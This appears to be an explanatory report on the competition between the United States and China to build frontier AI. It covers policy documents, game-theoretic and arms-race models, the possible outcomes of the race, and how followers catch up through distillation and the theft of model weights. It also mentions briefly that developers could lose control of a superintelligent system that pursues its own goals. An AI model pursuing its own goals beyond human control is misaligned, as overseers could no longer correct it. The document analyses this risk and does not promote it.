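# The race between major powers to build the most capable AI, and whether it would leave one winner

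## What the race is, who is in it and what winning would mean

The AI race is the competition among states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Commentators began to speak of an AI race in the mid-2010s, and governments have since adopted the term. The Trump administration, for example, titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Much of the interest in the race comes from a forecast that the first state to reach some advanced level of AI will take most of the economic and military gains, while its rivals survive with little influence. This outcome is called winner-take-most, and winner-take-all is its extreme case. Some people add that such a race favours whichever competitor accepts the fewest constraints that slow it down, such as safety testing, law, public consent or moral restraint.

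### The systems and the words for them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train one, developers run a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, over huge amounts of text and practice problems, and a procedure changes the values until the program performs well. Training and running a model takes compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that Xin Guobin, a Chinese vice minister of industry, put his country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June 2026. One exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. Compute depends on physical equipment and power, so a rival can estimate how much a country has and sometimes withhold the parts. The trained parameters are much harder to control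 because they are a file. If a developer publishes them, which is called releasing open weights, anyone with enough compute can run or modify the model.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Governments use both terms loosely. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that at least match humans in all cognitive domains and also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "Americans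 invented SI". He was using "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general.

The space race had milestones that everyone could see, such as a landing on the moon. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI has no such finish line, because development is continuous and researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. That is a fair objection to the idea of a single moment of victory, but it doesn't rule out the winner-take-most forecast, since a lead could become decisive without anyone being able to say exactly when.

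Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It matters to the race because a state that built a superintelligence it could not align would not clearly have won anything. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the American government's strategy as archived by AGORA, acknowledges part of the difficulty. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

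### Three contests under one name

The "AI race" can refer to a race to build the most capable system, to adopt AI across the economy, or to deploy it in armed forces. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. For example, a country whose firms never build the best model might still be the first to use a good one in all its ports and power stations.

In its AI plan, the American administration says it wants the United States to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and to lead in applying them. It identifies slow adoption, particularly in large established organisations, as the bottleneck. It also tells the Defense Department and the intelligence community to keep comparing how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI.

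Chinese policy has the same three strands in different proportions. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) describes officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. China's industry ministry announced that more than 30 percent of the country's large industrial enterprises used AI by December 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026). Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 gives priority to what Chinese planners call "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

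Treating the contests as one produces odd disputes about who is ahead. In the same month that Mr Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, China's planning commission claimed the world lead in the speed of AI development and the scale of its application, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). The two claims may conflict on speed of development, but they don't on scale of application, since China could be first in use and second in capability.

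The winner-take-most forecast rests mainly on the first contest, building frontier systems, where people have proposed a mechanism by which one state could shut the others out. Adoption can make a country richer and its army stronger, but it has no obvious point at which that would happen.

### What the competitors have declared

The boldest American statement came in November 2024, when the congressional commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. All 12 members voted to approve the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement on any one of them than a separate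 vote would be. The commission can only advise.

The Action Plan of July 2025 is government policy, and its aim is broader and vaguer. In the introduction, which the think tank CNAS excerpted in *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* has "economic and security benefits" instead. Mr Trump used stronger language in his own statement in the plan, calling it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Global Government Forum reported in *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. But he too was writing about leading in technology, and the administration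 does not argue in any of these statements that the leader will be able to disarm everyone else.

China's central document on AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its headline targets concern the use of AI. The government wants new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and it expects a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gives the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy, which is much more than the State Council wrote. Further down, the State Council's document also supports research on model architectures, AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source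 development, which are the inputs to the first contest.

The Five-Year Plan that the legislature passed in March 2026 keeps this balance. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The plan also contains a new phrase, "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) treats the phrase as notable but cautious, because it doesn't commit the government to a date or a single method. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of the English abbreviation.

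Some coverage made China's plan sound more urgent. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. In Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, the passage on "unconventional measures" lists integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and similar weak points, and AI appears in the next passage, among the scientific frontiers. The distinction is small, because AI runs on integrated circuits. In November 2026, three Chinese agencies followed with a roadmap for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the chips that do AI's arithmetic, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). Beijing is clearly paying for the means to build frontier systems, but whether it is racing to superintelligence is disputed.

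Other governments have set themselves different goals:

- The European Union puts risk management first and hopes to make its rules a global benchmark, as Scott describes it.
- The United Kingdom undertook in January 2025 to expand its public AI research computing twentyfold by 2030.
- Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are putting oil wealth into very large data centres, many of them with American chips and partners.
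- India's strategy, on Scott's account, starts from domestic priorities such as agriculture and healthcare.
- Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, with the stated ambition of becoming the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it.
- South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers and subsidises domestic firms that build their own large models.

### Private firms build the American systems

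In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models with private money, and no government department trains one. The Action Plan presents the government's task as creating the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". Even the Manhattan Project for AI that the commission proposed would have worked through contracts with such companies, whereas the US Army ran the original project.

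The leading American firm's nearest rival may be another American firm, so the pressure to hurry would persist even if China dropped out. The US government influences the pace indirectly, through contracts, permits, export rules and law. Before a superior model can add to national power, the government has to obtain it, by purchase or compulsion, and a company with a large enough lead might be able to bargain.

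China's frontier developers are mostly companies too, though the state steers them more closely. A country's stated aims are therefore an imperfect guide to what its developers build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence, a goal that is not in the State Council's document.

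### Some terms from game theory

People who argue about the race often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice, though the result may not be good for anyone.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Suppose two states each choose between caution and racing. If both choose caution, each gets 3 points; if both race, each gets 1; if only one races, it gets 4 and the cautious state gets 0. Racing then earns a state one point more than caution whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had chosen caution. This result depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about what they are in the AI race.

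Contest sharpness describes how strongly a small difference in speed or effort changes the chance of winning. In a formula that economists owe to Gordon Tullock, a competitor who puts in effort *x* against a rival's *y* wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where the exponent *r* is the sharpness. Take a competitor with 10 percent more effort than its rival. With r = 1 it wins 52 percent of the time, with r = 10 it wins 72 percent, and with r = 50 it wins 99 percent. In a blunt contest a state can afford a safety test that costs it a few percent of its speed. In a very sharp one the same test could cost it nearly everything.

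### How the race could end

The race could end with a single dominant state holding what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A state could hold such an advantage without using it. Amadori and colleagues note that some of those who expect one hope that a coalition of democracies would get it and then offer its rivals a settlement.

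The race could also leave two or three roughly equal powers with frontier systems, none able to overpower the others. A third possibility is wide diffusion, in which many countries run systems close to the best, perhaps because developers keep releasing open-weight models. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly supports something like this. He said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". This position also serves China's interests, as Scott points out, because Chinese open models shape technical standards and reduce dependence on American technology.

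The last possibility is a catastrophe with no winner. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues its own goals, and it would then matter little which country had built it.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion along similar lines. Adherents of what they call the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or firm with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace and power of the technology, and differ mainly in expecting humans, including the winner, to lose control of it. A third group, labelled "replacement", expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order among states.

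### The chain of claims behind the forecast

The strong form of the single-winner forecast is right only if several conditions all hold. Here, the leader is the state with the most capable systems, a follower is any state trying to match it, and the lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has.

1. **The race continues.** Rivalry keeps the competitors going, and no agreement stops or slows them before the decisive stage.
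2. **Followers stay behind.** Copying, theft, open weights and independent discovery do not reduce the lag to nothing before that stage.
3. **The lead compounds.** AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so that the better system improves faster and the gap widens by itself. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and an Anthropic pitch to investors with the prediction that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.
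4. **Capability becomes power.** The leader turns its systems into weapons, defences and industrial output that rivals cannot match. The candidates include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and mass-produced drone swarms.
5. **Nobody stops it in time.** Followers who see the advantage coming fail to prevent it by sabotage or by a preventive attack, that is, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
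6. **The winner keeps control.** The systems go on serving the state that built them.

A person can find each of these six claims plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion, because it depends on all of them being true. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 53 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

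A milder forecast is that a state could end up with most of the gains through markets, technical standards and early investment, without runaway research or the ability to disarm anyone. The Action Plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem is a claim of this milder kind, although the word "dominance" in the same introduction suggests the stronger one.

The claim that the least constrained competitor wins is separate from both. It depends on how sharp the contest is and on whether constraints slow a competitor down. Some constraints, such as testing that catches faults early, might speed it up. The claim could be true or false whether the race leaves one survivor or three.

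## Why states race even when each would prefer not to

One state can win the AI race only if the race continues until it is far enough ahead. A government may speed up even if it believes everyone would be better off going slower, because it fears being the only one to hold back. Theorists have explained this in several ways, and the differences matter because a promise of restraint that would end one kind of race would be useless in another.

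### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began putting the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes that it has shaped thinking about arms races much as supply and demand have shaped thinking about markets. The model has two equations, one for each state:

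dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the amounts of arms the two states hold, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts change. Each rate is the sum of three terms:

- *ky* and *lx* are each state's reaction to its rival. The more the rival has, the faster a state builds, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly it responds.
- −*ax* and −*by* are what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a state already has, the more they cost it, and this slows further building.
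- *g* and *h* are grievances, a constant pressure to arm that doesn't depend on what the rival holds.

The build-up settles at a stable level if the product of the two fatigue coefficients, *ab*, is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients, *kl*.

Suppose that k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10. When each state has 5 units of arms, each adds arms at a rate of 5 − 10 + 10 = 5. At 10 units each, the rate is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0, and building stops. If both had 15, they would cut back. Here *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1.

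Now suppose the two states become more sensitive to each other, so that *k* and *l* rise to 3, while their grievances and everything else stay the same. At 10 units each, the rate is 30 − 20 + 10 = 20, and at 20 units each it is 30, so the build-up gets faster as it goes on. If the states start with 10 units each, they have about 44 each after one unit of time and about 138 each after two.

Because the condition depends on the product *kl*, one calm state can be enough to keep the build-up limited. With k = 3 and l = 1, *kl* is 3, still less than 4, so the build-up settles, but at 50 units for the nervous state and 30 for the calm one. Two calm states would have stopped at 10 each.

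Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For example, if every fatigue coefficient is 2 and every reaction coefficient is 1.2, any two of the countries would be stable on their own. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, for a combined strength of 2.4, which is more than fatigue can offset.

Slow reactions can also upset the balance. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which each state responds to an earlier situation, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. They prove that even when *ab* exceeds *kl*, the balance breaks down if the delay exceeds a certain limit, and that this limit is only a third as long as an earlier analysis had found. In the first example above, their formula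 puts the limit at about half a unit of time. With a longer delay, the two states overshoot, correct too late and swing ever more widely.

In AI, *x* and *y* could stand for compute or for spending on it. Fatigue would include the cost of data centres and public objections to them, and grievance would include any motive unrelated to the rival, such as profit. If most of the American build-up comes from companies chasing customers, it reflects grievance (*g*) more than reaction to the rival (*k*), and Chinese restraint would slow it only a little.

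The model is a better aid to thought than a forecasting tool. Richardson himself said the equations described only "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He checked them against the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the equations allowed. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to somebody else. Later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both became nuclear powers.

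### The security dilemma

People who do stop to think may still end up racing. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. A state arms for its own safety, and its neighbours arm in turn because they can't be sure that safety is all it wants. They all end up less safe, even if safety was all that any of them wanted.

Robert Jervis asked in 1978, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, why the problem is much worse at some times than at others. He thought that it depended on two things. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive arms from offensive ones. Together they give four situations:

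| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | The most dangerous case. Each state fears a first blow and can't show that it means no harm. | The dilemma is real but milder, since a state can make itself safe without threatening others much. |
| Arms can be told apart | A peaceful state can show its intentions by its choice of arms, but aggression still pays. | The safest case. |

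Nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the reasons for concern, including new biological weapons and systems that could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems, and that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a security dilemma depends on what governments fear, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

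Jervis's other test is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI is easier to judge on this test, and it does badly. A model that finds software flaws helps both engineers trying to repair them and spies trying to exploit them. A missile shield is defensive in the ordinary sense, but it threatens a rival that relies on being able to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

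One proposed remedy, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military uses of AI from civilian ones. This would help less than one might hope, because the owner of a general-purpose model can put it to military use without visibly changing it. A fortress, by contrast, is recognisably defensive because it can't be moved into enemy territory. The distinction also wouldn't separate defence from attack, since military uses include both.

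*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes a "technological security dilemma" already under way. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. A state magazine has an interest in starting the story with the American restrictions, but the cycle is the same wherever the account begins. Neither government has to want escalation for it to happen.

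### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether reassurance can break such a loop depends on what each state would do if it were certain of the other's restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway. These are the payoffs used earlier, with country A's score first:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Even if B could prove that it will be cautious, A would still get a higher payoff by racing. A would also know that it can win, so it would race. Changing the outcome requires changing the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties.

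The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, and each is tempted to run off after a hare. To turn the table above into a stag hunt, it is enough to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country prefers caution if it expects caution from the other, and prefers racing if it expects racing, so mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria. Which one results depends on trust. With these numbers, A should be cautious if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to be cautious. At 40 percent, caution is worth 1.2 on average and racing 1.4. At 60 percent, caution is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. An inspection that raised A's estimate from 40 to 60 percent would therefore move A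 from racing to caution without any penalties.

One reason racing alone might be worth only 2 is that the winner might lose control of what it built. If a controllable system is worth 4 to a lone racer and an uncontrollable one is worth nothing, an even chance of losing control lowers the average to 2. If the other payoffs stay fixed, the game becomes a stag hunt once that chance passes 25 percent. Two governments that disagree only about the risk of catastrophe could therefore be playing different games.

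Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. They think a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the systems and damage to liberal democracy. A government that accepted this would have stag-hunt payoffs, but it might still race. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. This is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and it can persist even though both would rather leave it.

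A country with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs has an incentive to pretend that it is in a stag hunt, so other states have little reason to believe its assurances unless they involve a sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state could signal cooperative intentions by sharing its research on AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This may be a good idea for other reasons, but it is a weak signal. As they acknowledge, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a state determined to race would have a motive to share. Deciding not to build a large data centre would be much more convincing.

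### A prize for arriving first

In Richardson's model, states build up weapons with no finish line, and each extra unit of arms counts for about as much as the one before. Research is different if the first to make a discovery gets something the second can't have. Economists have studied this in patent races.

In a model that Glenn Loury published in 1979, each firm decides how much to invest, and its investment buys a rate of discovery, λ, which is roughly its chance of success per year. With two firms, the chance that firm 1 gets the patent is

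λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose both firms have a rate of 0.1 a year. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the discovery arrives after five years on average. If both double their rate, each still has a 50 percent chance, but the discovery arrives after two and a half years on average. Loury found that firms in this position invest more in total than would be best for society, because each firm counts its own better odds as a gain and ignores that they come partly at its rivals' expense. Patients at least benefit from getting a new drug sooner, but if the discovery is an AI system that nobody yet knows how to control, its earlier arrival could be the worst part.

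In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers added position to models of races, with competitors advancing step by step and able to see how far the others have got. When progress involves no luck, a firm that is clearly behind gives up because it knows the leader can beat it whatever it spends. The leader can then slow to the pace it would have chosen alone. When progress depends partly on luck, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

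This is the logic behind a common argument in Washington. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. If Harris and Vickers are a good guide, a large enough lead might make the race less intense.

A firm that has fallen far behind can drop out and lose nothing more, but a state may think that quitting would put it in danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing believe the free world's survival is at stake, and a Chinese official could fear American dominance just as much. If losing is a disaster, a state that is behind has reason to keep racing even when it is unlikely to win. It may also misjudge the gap or hope to copy the leader.

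The side that is behind can also switch to a different race. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that when a military technology favors whoever is already ahead, the weaker side has an incentive to choose another one. Chinese AI developers may be doing a peaceful version of this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, they are "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of the constraints on their industry.

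### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

All these theories assume at least two racers, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public words and actions don't clearly show it trying to reach superintelligence first. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and argues that American companies are the ones racing.

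Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives more detailed evidence. China's "AI+" plan, the State Council document described earlier, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

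This evidence varies in strength. An omission from a plan proves little, because governments do hide weapons programmes. The money is better evidence of what Chinese firms can afford than of what they want. The scattered compute is stronger evidence, because a huge cluster of chips is hard to hide. The sources also overlap, because the *Transformer* article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper.

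Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Chinese order from October 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *Transformer* acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist speaks openly about AI that improves itself. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

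In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. A party that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it might also decide to build it. But a party that fears losing control would rather hold back if its rival did too, and when both sides share that fear, the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

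The American government isn't racing single-mindedly either. *Transformer* quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if it is racing to build superintelligence.

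The best reply to the sceptics is that this could change quickly. China has capable companies, a growing stock of compute and a government that can redirect both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI. A state that waited for proof might act too late. This is a fair point, but American preparations for a Chinese race are among the things most likely to start one. *Transformer* reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the American Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but it describes the kind of reaction that Richardson's *k* represents.

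On current evidence, companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, and the two governments are competing over chips, adoption and military uses. The Chinese state may be trying to reach superintelligence first, but this has not been established.

### Races against an overestimated rival

States have raced before against rivals that were hardly competing. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about German work on uranium. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany did start a programme. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a nuclear bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

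A race can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind Germany was in developing an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

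The missile gap followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence projected that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellite photographs had come in, an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably smaller. The United States was well ahead, but the mistaken belief in a gap had helped to start a real race, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up in turn and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

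Governments also underestimate their rivals. In 1949 American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. The history therefore justifies studying a rival's capabilities more closely, but not assuming that the rival is always weak.

Qian thinks Americans are now overestimating China. On a trip to Washington, she asked how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips.

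Some of the exaggeration has come from people who stood to gain from it. *Transformer* cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress, and recommends that any government-run AGI project spend heavily on finding out how advanced China really is. Its suggestions include tracking how much electricity Chinese data centres use and how many chips smugglers bring in. These figures would show what China could build, but its leaders' intentions are much harder to observe.

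## How followers catch up with the leader

One state can win the race outright only if its rivals stay behind until its lead becomes decisive. Followers in AI have so far trailed by months, rarely by more than a year. They get ideas from published papers, know-how from people who change jobs, and sometimes complete models from developers who give them away, but advanced chips are much harder to get.

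### Ideas and the people who carry them

Ideas are the easiest thing to copy. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to read. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best models, but a rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the training compute of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, at about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

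A follower that knows something works still has to learn how to make it work. This requires experiments and then a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader makes further progress. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed by copying, they could skip most of those experiments.

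Staff know much that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and a researcher who changes employers can pass this on in the first week. But people move in both directions, and the leader can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leader can also use its followers' ideas. DeepSeek has published methods that reduce the cost of training and running models, and its American rivals are free to use them.

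These channels keep followers from falling far behind, but they favour followers only slightly. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and according to Epoch's essay, borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a difference that large.

### Copying a finished model

When a developer releases a model's weights, followers get the whole model at once, but not the training data or the know-how to build the next one. Running it takes a lot of chips at first, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Because most of the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, open weights now help other countries more than they help China. Developers can also stop releasing weights. Meta's chief executive published an essay in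 2024 called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 the company released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without the weights.

A follower can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation. It sends that model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

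Distillation works best for narrow skills. R1 scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and a distilled model with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters (those it uses for each token) scored 84 percent. But on graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72 percent and the distilled model 34 percent. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

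Distillation always leaves some lag, because the follower can't start until it has access to the rival's model. The leader can limit that access by banning suspicious accounts or offering its strongest model only to selected customers. A good reasoning model also needs a lot of training by trial and error, for which the follower must supply its own compute.

Followers can get around most of these obstacles by stealing a model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fit on a portable hard drive. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more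 investment.

A follower that steals the leader's model catches up at once, but falls behind again when the leader trains a better one. Stolen methods may be more useful in the long run, though the follower still needs chips to use either. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

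### How large the lag is

Researchers usually measure the lag by giving many models the same tests, finding the earliest leading model that did as well as the follower's, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a statistical method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends on its ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

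p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

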